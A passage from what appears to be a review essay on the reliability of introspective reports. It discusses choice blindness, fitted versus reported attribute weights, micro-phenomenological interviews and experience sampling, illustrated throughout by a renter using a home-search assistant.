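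With faces, the test has the opposite problem. Participants later identified only 53% of the switches they had reported at the time. They could surely also forget switches they had noticed but not reported, so the 29% may be too low.

The pupil data fit the idea that people noticed some switches without mentioning them. In both experiments, pupils were wider after a switch than after an ordinary trial, whether or not the person mentioned the switch. From pupil size alone, the researchers could tell switched from ordinary trials 66% of the time with photographs and 61% with faces. They did no better than chance at telling which switches people would mention.

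That last result doesn't establish that mentioned and unmentioned switches surprise people equally, because the study may have had too little data to detect a difference. The pupil analyses covered 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second, and the important groups were smaller. With photographs, only 11 people supplied usable recordings of switches they neither called out nor identified later, in 16 trials altogether. Grassi and colleagues calculated that about 20 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect, and that with fewer than 16 a two-sided test would have less than a 60% chance. An earlier pupil study by Pärnamets and colleagues found larger responses to the switches that people corrected.

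Pupil size alone also can't show whether someone noticed a switch. With faces, pupils widened even for switches that participants neither mentioned nor identified afterwards. Grassi and colleagues think these participants noticed. Pärnamets and colleagues, who also saw pupils widen on uncorrected switches, suggested that the widening reflected mental effort in people who were unaware of the change.

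Grassi and colleagues call their evidence for silent noticing conclusive, and for their photograph experiment that seems about right. It is less clear how far the result applies to the original card trick, where people called out 13% of switches instead of 56%. The researchers expect silent noticing there too, perhaps because people don't want to accuse an experimenter of cheating, but they concede that the reasons for keeping quiet may differ.

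Vogel (2024), working with the Lund group, reports an experiment in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* that limits this explanation. Two hundred people judged pairs of faces online and could reject a switched face without an awkward conversation, by pressing a button marked "I actually preferred the other face". The half who knew nothing about the switches missed 58% of them. The other half were told to expect switches and catch them, yet still missed 24%, which reluctance to complain can hardly explain. Some of these people must have forgotten which of two unfamiliar faces they had picked, stopped paying attention, or found the faces too similar to care about.

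Participants who missed a switch were also more likely to pick the switched-in face when they saw the same pair again. The false feedback may have changed what they liked. But people miss switches more often when they are nearly indifferent between the faces, and in that case they might well have chosen differently the second time anyway.

In another of Vogel's experiments, 80 people dragged a cursor to the face they preferred. On some trials the computer forced the cursor off course and swapped the faces' positions, so participants ended up with the face they wanted after a movement that looked like a mistake. They rejected that face 59% of the time, with high confidence. People seem to work out what they chose partly from what they saw themselves do.

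Whether a renter sincerely defends a flat she rejected or is just too polite to object, a home-search assistant records a false reason. But the remedies differ. A polite renter needs an easy way to say "that isn't the one I picked", while one who has forgotten her choice needs to see both flats again. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues have tried another remedy, an interview that guides people back to the moment of choosing. People probably also notice more switches when they care about the choice. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of the switches, although the researchers' own use of a prize draw to motivate participants made no difference.

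### Comparing reported weights with choices

Choice blindness experiments test whether people recognise their choice. They are weaker evidence about whether people know what drove a choice they really made. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) addressed that second question with a task very close to the renter's.

Across five studies, they analysed data from 1,144 people, of whom 723 made their own choices and 421 watched someone else's. Each chooser saw 100 pairs of options, described in a table by nine attributes. In two studies the options were hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Everyone had to wait seven seconds before choosing, to discourage careless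 clicking.

The researchers then estimated each person's attribute weights, meaning how much each attribute counted in her choices. In the fullest version of their model, the value of option $A$ is

$$V(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,x_i(A)$$

where $x_i(A)$ is how $A$ scores on attribute $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of that attribute, from −1 to 1. The probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

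$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(V(A)-V(B))}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that the person picks the higher-valued option more consistently. Take a renter with a weight of 0.8 on quiet, 0.4 on size and nothing else. The courtyard flat scores 0.9 for quiet and 0.3 for size, so its value is 0.84. The main-road flat scores 0.2 and 0.9, for a value of 0.52. If $\beta$ is 5, she will choose the courtyard about 83% of the time. Fitting the model means running this in reverse, by searching for the weights that make her 100 actual choices most likely.

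Many people take shortcuts, though. They may decide on a single attribute and ignore the rest, count every attribute they care about equally, or note only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. These shortcuts combine with the full method to give six ways of choosing. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person's choices and averaged the resulting weights according to how probable each method was. Only 40% of people used the full method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they probably marked some accurate reports as wrong.

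After the 100 choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. Morris and colleagues correlated each person's nine reported weights with her nine fitted weights. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights follow exactly the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
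|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named their whole method correctly (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations are much higher than specialists expected. The researchers described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, from three people. Senior faculty were furthest off, with a mean of 0.32. The experts were much more accurate about how often people could name their whole method, predicting 36%, which almost exactly matched the result.

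Nisbett and Wilson could still reply that choosers were applying common knowledge, or drawing conclusions from watching their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each of 421 observers with one chooser. The observer saw the chooser's options and decisions one by one, clicked the same buttons, and then tried to report the chooser's weights and method. Only observers earned a bonus for accuracy. Even so, their average correlation was lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes (roughly 0.63) and by 0.25 for films (roughly 0.32). They were also less likely to identify the whole method.

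Observers who had only watched a stranger choose between homes reached 0.63, so they could recover a good deal of what mattered to that person. A system with 100 of the renter's choices may therefore not need her to say very much. For films, her own report would add more. The prediction standard requires this comparison between self-reports and observers' inferences, but Morris and colleagues tested reports about past choices and did not use them to predict new ones.

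Choosers had information that observers lacked, but it needn't have come from introspection. A chooser could remember previous flats, or have a theory about herself, such as that she would hate a small home. Morris and colleagues think such sources are unlikely to explain all of the difference, because people with more experience of renting or of choosing films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their chooser did no better than other observers. The researchers accept that neither result is conclusive.

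Another possibility is that some people set themselves a rule. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they made their choices, though not that they would have to report it. Someone who decides on the third trial to go by size, then follows that rule 97 times, only has to remember her decision, not discover a hidden weight. About half the people in the home-rental studies relied on one attribute and could get a perfect correlation by naming it. Removing them lowers the averages only a little, as the table shows, but people who weighed several attributes may also have been following a policy they had put into words. For the assistant's purposes, a remembered policy is as useful as an introspected weight. The difference matters more for a choice like the renter's, which she makes once, in person, with traffic going by.

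The format may also have helped. Real flats don't come with a table of nine scores, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes nobody has pointed out to them, and that the weights people use in such a table may not match the ones they would use in life. They also excluded about a fifth of the choosers they had recruited, for rushing the instructions, failing comprehension checks or admitting to paying little attention, and an app's users will include many such people.

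The researchers checked people's reports against weights inferred from their choices, assuming that each person used the same weights throughout and that attributes didn't interact. If the renter minds a small kitchen only when the flat has no living room, the model will miss it. When the researchers simulated choices from known weights, the model recovered those weights almost perfectly and identified the correct shortcuts for at least 80% of the simulated people. However, real people may not fit the model's assumptions as the simulated people did. Morris and colleagues argue that any such mismatch adds noise, so true accuracy is probably higher than the reported figures. This is plausible if the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in people's reports. The argument could fail if both simplify in the same way, for example if people who describe themselves with a neat list of weights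 leave out the same interactions as the model does.

Accuracy varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tried to predict it from questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, a test of attention, a test of reasoning, and experience with the kind of choice. None of these predicted accuracy after correction for the number of comparisons, perhaps partly because a correlation over nine attributes is a noisy score for one person. Still, an assistant has no grounds for trusting the renter more because she says she knows herself well. It would do better to compare her stated weights with some of her choices.

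### Awareness of common biases

Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are aware of influences more unlikely than those in the home-rental studies, though not as unlikely as the position of a pair of stockings. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making* reports two studies, with 727 people in total, covering 11 well-known biases. One was anchoring, in which a number people happen to see first pulls their later estimates towards it. Another was the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Participants did a task designed to produce each bias and then reported whether and how they thought it had influenced them.

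Participants' reports tracked the actual influence, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.45, which is evidence against the view that such influences are always hidden. But correlations of that size mean the reports account for only about 9% to 20% of the variation in how much people were swayed. Some of the reports' accuracy might also come from general knowledge about which biases are strong, so a comparison with observers would be as valuable here as it was in the home-rental studies. As in those studies, there were large differences between people despite the modest average, and many participants were almost perfectly aware of the influence.

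Asking someone whether a bias influenced her is also different from waiting for her to mention it, because she then knows what to consider. A renter may never mention that a grim basement made the next flat look good, yet recognise the effect when the assistant asks about it. But she may also agree to a suggestion that isn't true, so developers who want to know about such effects should vary the order of the listings and measure how renters' judgements change.

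### When giving reasons changes the choice

People can misreport a choice they have already made, but explaining themselves can also alter the choice. Timothy Wilson, who had worked on the stockings experiment, later showed this with Jonathan Schooler in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). They had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who just gave ratings. In a second study, on choosing university courses, just asking students to consider every attribute of every course had a similar effect.

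Disagreeing with experts about jam is not obviously a mistake, since the renter should buy the jam she prefers even if the experts dislike it. In a later experiment, published in 1993, Wilson and colleagues used a better standard, which was how people felt about their choices afterwards. Participants looked at two kinds of poster and chose one to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons tended to choose a different kind from the others, and they were less satisfied with their posters when the researchers contacted them three weeks later.

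According to Wilson and colleagues, this happens because people who are asked for reasons find features that are easy to put into words and sound like good grounds for liking something. If those features happen to favour a different option, people change their minds and choose it. Over the following weeks their original feeling comes back, and they regret the choice. A renter might find it easy to say that one flat has two bathrooms and hard to say what she likes about the light in the other. If the assistant asks for her reasons before she decides, it could lead her to choose the flat with two bathrooms without recommending anything.

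This makes validation difficult. Suppose developers ask people for reasons, record their next choices, and find that the two agree well. The reasons may have been accurate, which would meet the standard of accuracy, or people may have adopted them after stating them, which would fail the standard of resistance to suggestion. The data would look the same in either case. Developers could separate these explanations by letting a random half of users choose before anyone asks them why. If both groups choose alike, asking probably had little effect on their choices. Morris and colleagues avoided most of the problem by collecting all 100 choices before asking questions, although their instruction to pay attention may have had some effect.

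These results don't show that reflection makes choices worse in general. Choosing a poster was a matter of taste, and people had little information to think through. If the renter has overlooked the length of the lease, she does need to think about her reasons.

### What the renter can be expected to know

People best answer questions about features they could see, compared deliberately, and used in several recent choices. For example, the renter will probably answer "How much did traffic matter to you in these ten flats?" better than someone who has studied her choices. Her answer is most useful when she has made few choices or when the flats differed in too many ways at once for her choices to reveal much. Developers can also combine her answer with her choices statistically, weighting each by its accuracy.

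She would find it harder to say how she combined those features. Between a third and a half of Morris and colleagues' participants described their whole method correctly, which is two to three times the chance rate, but most still got it wrong. If the assistant needs to know whether she would ever trade quiet for space, it should show her a very large flat on a slightly noisier street and see whether she chooses it.

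For influences she had no reason to think about, such as the order of the listings, an experiment provides better evidence than her report, which is weak. Developers already control the order and can shuffle it with little effort, whereas asking her about it takes her time and may suggest to her that the order mattered.

None of these experiments could test whether quiet is one of her values. A fitted weight of 0.8 on quiet would be the same whether she wants quiet for its own sake or only as a means to something else, and it has no scale that would let the assistant compare her with her flatmate.

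## Guided interviews about single moments of experience

In the switched-photograph experiments, researchers asked people why they had chosen a face. Micro-phenomenologists think this is the wrong question. They would ask the renter to recall a single moment, such as the few seconds in the courtyard flat when she made up her mind, and help her describe how it unfolded. Psychologists tried something similar more than a century ago and gave it up, so micro-phenomenology has to avoid what went wrong then.

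### The quarrel over thought without images

In the early twentieth century, Edward Titchener's laboratory at Cornell University trained people to observe their own thinking. These observers reported that every thought came with images, sensations or feelings of movement. At Würzburg in Germany, Oswald Külpe and his colleagues collected reports of thoughts without any image or sensation. Each side criticised the other's methods, and neither could examine the other's observers directly. The behaviourist John B. Watson took the quarrel as a reason to study behaviour instead.

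Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), who defend introspection, revisit this episode in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*. Citing a re-reading of the old texts, they argue that observers in both places described much the same thing, a vague and fleeting process that seemed to carry the whole meaning of a situation, and that the two schools then interpreted it to suit their theories.

If that is right, the reports were better than the theories built on them. This is only a partial defence, though, because people could agree on a vague description and still not know whether an image was present. Similarly, two interviewers might both record that the courtyard flat "just felt right" to the renter, but one might classify this as peace and the other as safety.

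Narrower questions worked better. Wilhelm Wundt, whose German laboratory came before both schools, asked mostly for simple judgements of duration, number or intensity, and his subjects were fairly accurate. In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters. They said they had seen the whole grid but could name only about four letters. When he asked for a single row, chosen at random, they could name three or four letters from it, which suggests that their claim to have seen the whole grid was roughly true. Bitbol and Petitmengin conclude that an interviewer should ask focused questions about what a person experienced and steer them away from explaining it.

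### How the interview works

The French psychologist Pierre Vermersch developed the interview, called the elicitation interview in older papers, to study teaching and professional work. Claire Petitmengin, whose doctoral supervisor was Francisco Varela, adapted it for cognitive science and added a way of analysing the transcripts. It is based on the premise that people usually notice what they are thinking about but not how they are thinking. For example, someone getting dressed may know that she picked her shoes for comfort without noticing that she first imagined how her feet would feel after an hour's walk.

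Heimann, Boelsbjerg and colleagues (2022), in *The lived experience of remembering a ‘good’ interview*, demonstrate the method by having one author, Katrin Heimann, interview another, Hanne Bess Boelsbjerg. An interview with the renter would follow the same steps:

1. Choose one occasion. The interviewer doesn't ask how she chooses flats, but about one moment in one flat, ideally a few seconds long and rarely more than a few minutes.
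2. Bring it back to mind. Where was she standing, and what could she hear? This is like retracing one's steps to find lost keys, and practitioners call it evocation.
3. Go through it in order, with questions such as "What happened then?" and "What happened just before that?"
4. Repeat her account in her own words and ask her to correct it.
5. Go back over parts of it in finer detail. If she says that she relaxed, the interviewer asks how she relaxed and what she noticed first.

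The interviewer never asks why, because that invites the renter to speculate about her reasons. The questions should also avoid suggesting what the experience contained. In *Toward a phenomenology of taking care*, Coupé and Ollagnier-Beldame (2022) prefer "What do you perceive?" to "What do you see?", because "see" implies that sight was what mattered. If the renter starts explaining that she has always liked quiet places, the interviewer leads her back to the bedroom window.

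Interviewers also look for signs that a person is recalling the moment rather than theorising about it. Her eyes lose focus and drift away from the interviewer. She speaks more slowly, falls silent, moves her hands, says "I" and gives concrete details. The present tense is ambiguous, because "I open the window" can describe either a relived moment or a habit. These signs are sensible, but someone vividly imagining something that never happened would probably show many of them too.

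In the demonstration, Heimann asked Boelsbjerg to think of one successful and one difficult interview from her own work. This took Boelsbjerg about 40 seconds. The interview about those 40 seconds lasted around three and a half hours, and Heimann ended it when Boelsbjerg was finding it hard to recall moments.

Boelsbjerg first said that the successful interview was valuable and that she had used it in a presentation. When Heimann asked how she had experienced this at the time, she said that a feeling of satisfaction had come first and that the presentation had probably occurred to her later, as an extra justification. A questionnaire would have recorded the presentation as one of her reasons for valuing the interview. The correction is encouraging, although nobody could check whether her second account was truer than her first.

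### From a transcript to a structure

Analysts first transcribe the recording, often including pauses and gestures. They then delete opinions, general remarks and anything else that doesn't describe the moment itself, along with passages where the person was unsure or the interviewer may have led her. People rarely describe a moment in the order it happened, so the analysts rearrange what remains into chronological order.

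From this, analysts work out the sequence of the experience over time, called its diachronic structure. Boelsbjerg first browsed openly through her memories. The successful interview soon came to mind by itself, she searched longer for a difficult one, and then she checked both choices. Analysts also describe what makes up each moment, called its synchronic structure. While checking her choice, Boelsbjerg felt connected to the woman she had interviewed. Heimann divided this moment into a visual part, in which Boelsbjerg saw the woman walking ahead of her, and a bodily part, a warm sensation in her stomach.

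Comparing several people's accounts then gives a more general structure. All five researchers Heimann interviewed began by searching openly until a memory came up that either suited the task or didn't, and three of them then re-examined their choice.

Rivière, Malo and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a BIP?*, applied the method to a larger set of experiences. They had 14 people cross a virtual plank high up on an unfinished skyscraper, and tried to break the illusion by playing "I Will Survive" in the room or taking away the real plank under their feet. The interviews turned up 57 episodes in which the illusion broke. The researchers had not planned 20 of these, including some that began when a participant saw a seagull with two heads. They could check parts of the accounts because they knew when the music had played and had recorded what each participant saw, whereas no such recording exists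 of the renter changing her mind.

Deciding what to delete takes a lot of judgement. Rivière and colleagues used verb tense, gestures and the direction of gaze to identify and drop passages that they did not consider descriptions of authentic experience. If these signs are poor, analysts will throw away true reports and keep vivid false ones, and the remaining data will look more trustworthy than they are. After the second interview, the researchers also began to investigate the seagull with participants, so later reports of it are not fully independent of the earlier ones, though this approach makes sense in an exploratory study.

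### Interviewing people about switched photographs

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) report the best-known test of the method. They repeated the Lund group's card trick, in which people usually fail to notice that they have been handed the photo of the face they rejected, and added an interview to some trials.

Thirty management and engineering students, none trained in the method, each looked at up to 15 pairs of faces and took as long as they liked to choose. Each student was to explain six choices, three of them after a switch. After two of the switches, the experimenter told the student to look carefully at the photograph and say why she had chosen it. After the other switch, the experimenter kept the photograph face down and interviewed her for 17 to 45 minutes about the moment of choosing before she turned it over.

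If a student spotted a switch at once, the experiment stopped. Otherwise, the researchers asked at the end whether anything had seemed odd, explained the trick, and had the student pick out the switched photographs.

| | After an interview | After the standard question |
|---|---|---|
| Switched photographs | 25 | 48 |
| Spotted at once | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Identified afterwards | 12 (48%) | 11 (23%) |
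| Not identified | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

Students therefore detected 20 of 25 switches after an interview and 16 of 48 without one. Elsewhere in the paper, Petitmengin and colleagues count 24 interviewed trials and 46 others, and discuss four missed switches instead of five. Those counts put the detection rate after an interview at 83% rather than 80%. The inconsistency hardly affects the result, but it is untidy in such a small study.

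The stopping rule complicates the comparison more. A student who caught a switch early never reached the later trials, which is probably why 30 people supplied only about 25 interviews. Comparing only the first switch each student faced is cleaner, since all 30 reached it. Of the 9 students who had an interview, 8 detected that switch, compared with 9 of the 21 who got the standard question. The difference remains, but it is now based on only nine interviews.

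Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the interview led people to recall the faces. They point out that a long delay should have made detection harder, and that the students could not have studied those faces more closely because they did not know which choices would lead to an interview. Students who spotted a switch immediately after the standard question had looked at the pair for almost 11 seconds on average, although two very slow choices account for much of that. Those who spotted one after an interview had looked for about three seconds. The interview seems to have helped people who had looked only briefly at the photographs.

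It is less clear which part of the interview helped. During the standard question, students explained their choice while looking at the wrong face, which may have interfered with their memory of the right one. Interviewed students finished their description before they saw the wrong face. They also pictured the original faces repeatedly for at least a quarter of an hour. Perhaps anyone who kept the card face down and rehearsed the faces would do as well, even if the experimenter asked "why" throughout. Researchers could test this with a third group who do that.

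The interviewer also knew that the photograph was the wrong one. Petitmengin and colleagues considered hiding this from interviewers but decided against it because they wanted to stay close to the original experiment, in which one person both performed the trick and asked the questions. They add that the interviewer could not affect a choice the student had already made, and that they checked that interviewers gave no hints about the chosen face. They grant that an interviewer might convey nonverbally a wish for the student to notice the switch. But they think this wish would only make the interviewer apply the method more conscientiously, so they see no sense in preventing it.

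The check for verbal hints is useful, but the last part of the reply is weak. An interviewer who knows that the photograph is wrong may press longer for features that distinguish the two faces, or watch the student too expectantly as she turns it over. Every interview followed a switch, so the interviewer always had this knowledge. It also means nobody knows how many people would reject the right photograph after half an hour of questioning. A second experimenter could solve both problems by performing the trick and leaving half of the photographs discussed in interviews unswitched.

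An interview might also make people readier to speak up. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reported that many people notice a switch and say nothing, and someone who has just spent half an hour as the authority on her own experience may feel freer to object. Petitmengin and colleagues think the interview gives people more confidence in their own mental processes. However, they told all the students about the trick and invited them to identify the switched photographs. Students still failed to identify two-thirds of the switches after the standard question, so reluctance to object probably isn't the whole explanation.

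### Remembering a face and describing a choice

Petitmengin and colleagues take the high detection rate as strong support for what people said about how they chose. This doesn't follow directly, because a student could recognise that she has the wrong photograph by remembering a face, and still misdescribe how she made her decision.

One of their own transcripts shows the difficulty. A student called Rodolphe took two seconds to choose and then talked about the choice for seventeen and a half minutes. He described scanning one face from top to bottom, scanning the other, and returning to the first. He then described a camera pulling back to show a tall photographer and a window, put women from earlier photographs into the scene, and decided that it was probably in a small town. All of this seems unlikely to have happened in two seconds. He said of a feeling of frustration, "I exacerbate all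 these things for you to understand". When he turned the photograph over, he correctly said that it wasn't the one he had chosen.

Decision times provide some better evidence for the descriptions. Students who described their choice as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and those who described having trouble deciding had taken 4.5. The researchers suggest also recording eye movements, to check whether someone who says she looked at the left-hand face first did so.

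The interviews were also far more informative than the standard answers, averaging 2,900 words compared with 208. Some students compared the faces feature by feature, or mentally laid one over the other. Others went by feeling, imagining the woman queuing at a bakery or wondering how she would react if they said hello.

According to Petitmengin and colleagues, all the interviewed students who missed the switch had chosen by feeling, while most of those who caught it had at least partly compared features. In three of the four missed cases they discuss, the descriptions were particularly detailed and consistent. The numbers are very small, and the researchers looked for the pattern afterwards. If the pattern holds, it matters for evidence about values, because a test based on recognising what one chose would reveal least about people who choose by feeling, like the renter who says that a flat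 felt like home.

Petitmengin and colleagues called for a repeat of their 2013 experiment with more people. Nine years later, Heimann and colleagues cited the experiment, but no repeat of it, to defend the method against the charge of confabulation. They also suggested that the result could be read as reversing Nisbett and Wilson's. Petitmengin and colleagues had made a more modest claim. They agreed that people are usually unaware of how they decide and claimed only that guidance can help. Until someone runs the experiment with interviewers who don't know about the switches, it would be reasonable to believe that the interview improves memory for the options and to leave open how far it improves the explanation of the choice.

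### What makes an interview good

All five researchers Heimann interviewed, who were experienced interviewers themselves, judged an interview mainly by a sense of connection or contact with the other person. Several felt this in the body, for instance as warmth around the heart. Heimann and her colleagues had expected them to rely on the interview's design, the interviewee's ability to describe things, and the interviewer's skill in guiding without suggesting.

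All five had co-written the study, and all had picked memories in which they were the interviewer. Their interviewees may have felt no such connection. Heimann and colleagues accept that the connection is at most a possible sign of success. Dennett worried about this kind of closeness. A renter who trusts her interviewer may remember more, but she may also be more willing to find the experience the interviewer seems to hope for. The pilot study could not separate these two effects.

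Heimann and colleagues propose further reasons to trust the results. A person's account should stay consistent when the interviewer returns to it, and similar structures should appear in different people's accounts. Other researchers should find the same structures when they repeat a study or analyse the same transcripts. The results should also fit those from other methods, such as EEG, which some researchers pair with these interviews.

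Consistency within an interview is weak evidence, because a person who has heard her account repeated back to her can easily keep it consistent. Similarity between people's accounts can come from the analysts' shared theory, as the dispute over imageless thought showed. Bitbol and Petitmengin acknowledge this risk and also hold that nobody can compare a report directly with the experience it describes, so the only checks involve agreement between people.

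That makes agreement between coders especially important, but these studies are weakest on this point. In the virtual-reality study, one author carried out the first three steps of the analysis alone, and the whole team then settled names and categories in discussion. Coupé and Ollagnier-Beldame explain their coding in detail but give no rate of agreement. Heimann and colleagues list agreement between analysts as a test, but their own pilot relies on similarities between interviewees. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it does not show how often team members would have agreed independently.

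The missing figure for agreement between analysts would not be hard to get. Two analysts could separately mark which passages in the same transcripts describe the moment itself, sort those passages into categories, and report a kappa for each step. Testing whether two interviewers get the same account from the same renter would take more effort, because the second would be asking about a memory that the first had already reworked.

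### What caregivers' accounts show about values

The study of taking care is closer to the subject of values than the experiments with faces are. Coupé and Ollagnier-Beldame interviewed 13 caregivers in France, including nurses, family doctors, psychotherapists, speech therapists and a dentist. Each caregiver chose a first meeting with a patient and described it. The researchers analysed seven of the transcripts.

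The researchers sorted what the caregivers did into gathering information, assessing and acting. Much of the information came from the caregivers' own bodies. One psychotherapist noticed that his breathing had changed and the back of his neck was tense, and concluded that something was wrong with the patient. A dentist held his breath and prepared himself for a longer appointment than usual. Caregivers also worked on themselves in ways an observer would not see, such as reassuring themselves, allowing themselves to have made a mistake, or trying to stay open and curious.

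These efforts are some evidence of what matters to the caregivers. Someone who notices that she is losing interest in a patient and makes herself listen appears to care about listening, whatever she would write on a questionnaire. The interview can also bring out concerns a person would never think to list, such as the renter's dread of the next noise.

However, the study does not measure values, and the method makes them hard to identify because an interviewer who doesn't ask why can hardly tell whether a person cares about something for its own sake. One caregiver described trying to stay reassuring while telling himself that this would make what came afterwards go well. That suggests reassurance was at least partly a means to something else, but the interviewer learned this only because the caregiver had happened to think it during the meeting.

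Analysts also remove general statements and opinions. If the renter said, "Quiet matters more to me than size", they would normally delete the sentence as a comment on her experience, unless she had that thought during the moment she was describing. Developers who want to know what she endorses on reflection would have to ask her separately, preferably after the interview, so that the question doesn't influence her description.

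Even the decision can be missing from a person's account of a choice. Coupé and Ollagnier-Beldame began with a model in which people collect information, identify what is relevant, decide, and then act. They removed deciding as a category because caregivers rarely described it, and the researchers mostly had to infer it from what the caregivers did next. The renter might likewise describe the window, the silence and her shoulders relaxing, and then asking about the deposit, with no moment in between when she weighed quiet against size.

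A home-search assistant couldn't spend an hour interviewing users about every few seconds of their experience. Its developers could interview a few dozen renters, use the results to find features missing from their listings, and then ask a much larger group about those features in ordinary questions. They would still need another method to measure how much each feature matters, because the interviews describe what a concern is like but provide no common scale for comparing people.

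## Reports sampled in daily life and ratings compared across people

In experience sampling, researchers signal people at random or scheduled times during ordinary life and ask what is going on at that moment. This relies less on memory than a micro-phenomenological interview, where a renter might describe a few seconds in a courtyard flat in rich detail, but nobody knows how much of them she has reconstructed. Those seconds may also have been unlike the rest of her week. With enough signals, researchers can estimate how often something happens, such as how many of her evenings traffic spoils.

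### A beep at a random moment

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt began developing one such method in the early 1970s. He calls it Descriptive Experience Sampling, and it goes like this:

1. The participant wears an earpiece while she does her laundry, drives to work or has lunch. It beeps about six times a day, at random.
2. After each beep she notes what was in her experience in the last moment before it.
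3. Within 24 hours, an interviewer spends about an hour asking her about the notes. They drop any beeps they don't get to.
4. They repeat this for around six days. The first day counts only as training, and the interviewer may discard later days if she is not yet describing her experience carefully.

The interviewer first asks what, if anything, was in the participant's experience at the moment of the beep. Asking what she was thinking would suggest that she was thinking. If she says she always talks to herself, the interviewer directs her back to that moment. The interviewer also treats phrases like "I guess" as a sign that she may be filling in details. Micro-phenomenologists take similar precautions, but here the beep comes at random, so neither person can choose a moment that makes a good story.

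The samples sometimes contradict what people believe about themselves. A participant called Donald had described his experience as mostly anxiety. Many of his samples contained anger at his children, which he denied until Hurlburt showed him them. A questionnaire would probably have missed this, because Donald could only have reported anger he knew about. The samples don't show what he values, though, because a father might be angry with his children for ignoring him or for repeatedly running into the road.

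People also seem to differ a great deal in how often they have feelings. Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt collected ten samples from each of 30 students. Five students had no feelings in any sample, while one had feelings in 90% of them. With only ten samples, someone who has feelings a tenth of the time would still have about a 35% chance of showing none. But if the differences are even half as large as they look, an assistant that inferred people's concerns from their emotions would learn much more about some users than about others.

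### Melanie's inner voice

Hurlburt invited Schwitzgebel, the sceptic about introspection, to help him interview a participant named Melanie, a recent college graduate. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel (2007) published the interviews, along with their disagreements, in *Describing Inner Experience*.

At her first beep, Melanie had just unpacked a large chair from her university and found a form for recording who would inherit it. She reported hearing a voice in her head say how funny this was. The voice was a woman's and had Melanie's accent, but it was lower and smoother than her own, and she insisted that it didn't seem to be hers. The words went by faster than she could have spoken them but didn't feel rushed. She also reported that a faint pinkish-yellow light, which she associated with finding things funny, filled her head.

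Melanie added that she hears this voice whenever she thinks, but her later samples undermined that claim. This didn't trouble Hurlburt, because he distrusts everyone's generalisations about their own experience but thinks people can learn to report single moments well. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the same mistaken belief had shaped her report of this moment. He noted that she had answered questions about the voice confidently and in convincing detail. That doesn't establish that her report was accurate, since people in the choice blindness experiments also gave confident, detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made.

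Hurlburt also had doubts about the report. Melanie first gave the voice's words in the past tense, but a voice commenting at the time would have used the present, so she was probably not repeating what she had heard. He treated the first interview mainly as practice for her.

Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel also disagreed about how to ask questions. Schwitzgebel asked Melanie whether the coloured light lay outside the roughly 120 degrees that a person can see at once. Hurlburt objected that this might lead her to fit an inner experience to the rules of eyesight. Melanie answered that she could see the light in every direction, including behind her. Hurlburt took this as a sign that the question had not influenced her much, but she could equally have been inventing an answer to a question she had never considered.

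Piccinini, in a review also titled *Describing Inner Experience*, endorses Hurlburt's suggestion that researchers should validate the method one person at a time. His example is Fran, a participant whose reports led Hurlburt to suppose that she could have several mental images at once. Hurlburt derived predictions from this and confirmed them. He also learned that she watched three televisions at the same time and counted money while holding an unrelated conversation. Nobody tested Melanie's reports this way.

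Hurlburt and Heavey also checked reliability by separately interviewing the same participants about the same beeps and coding the results. They found high agreement. Most studies using micro-phenomenological interviews lack a measure of agreement between interviewers. However, both men had helped develop the method, so they could have agreed because they shared a mistaken idea of what to look for.

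Even when coding is reliable, people may mean different things by the same word. According to Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel, some people who say they were "thinking" mean that they were talking to themselves, others that they saw an image, and others that they felt something in the chest or stomach and had no thought at all. Hurlburt suspects that children learn to apply the word to whatever most often goes on inside them. The renter and her flatmate might likewise both say on a questionnaire that noise "stresses" them and get the same score, though one means a tight jaw and the other a stream of worries about work.

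### Errors about experience as it happens

Hurlburt's method gives people less time to forget an experience before they report it. But Schwitzgebel (2007) argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people make large mistakes even about their current experience, while reflecting calmly.

His clearest example is vision. Most people he asks say they see a wide area, perhaps a square foot of desk, sharply all at once. He suggests they draw a playing card without looking at it, fix their eyes on a point ahead, and slowly bring the card in from the side at arm's length. They have to bring it surprisingly close to the centre before they can tell a jack from a queen. Because this tests eyesight rather than experience, he next asks people to keep their attention on one part of the scene while looking elsewhere. Most conclude that only a tiny, shifting area ever looked clear. He thinks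 they had missed this because they checked each object on the desk by looking straight at it.

Thought is harder to report on. Twenty-five philosophers spent a week of a 2002 summer seminar discussing whether thinking has an experiential character of its own, beyond images and feelings. At the end, 17 said it did and 8 said it did not, although they all had a week of their own thinking to examine.

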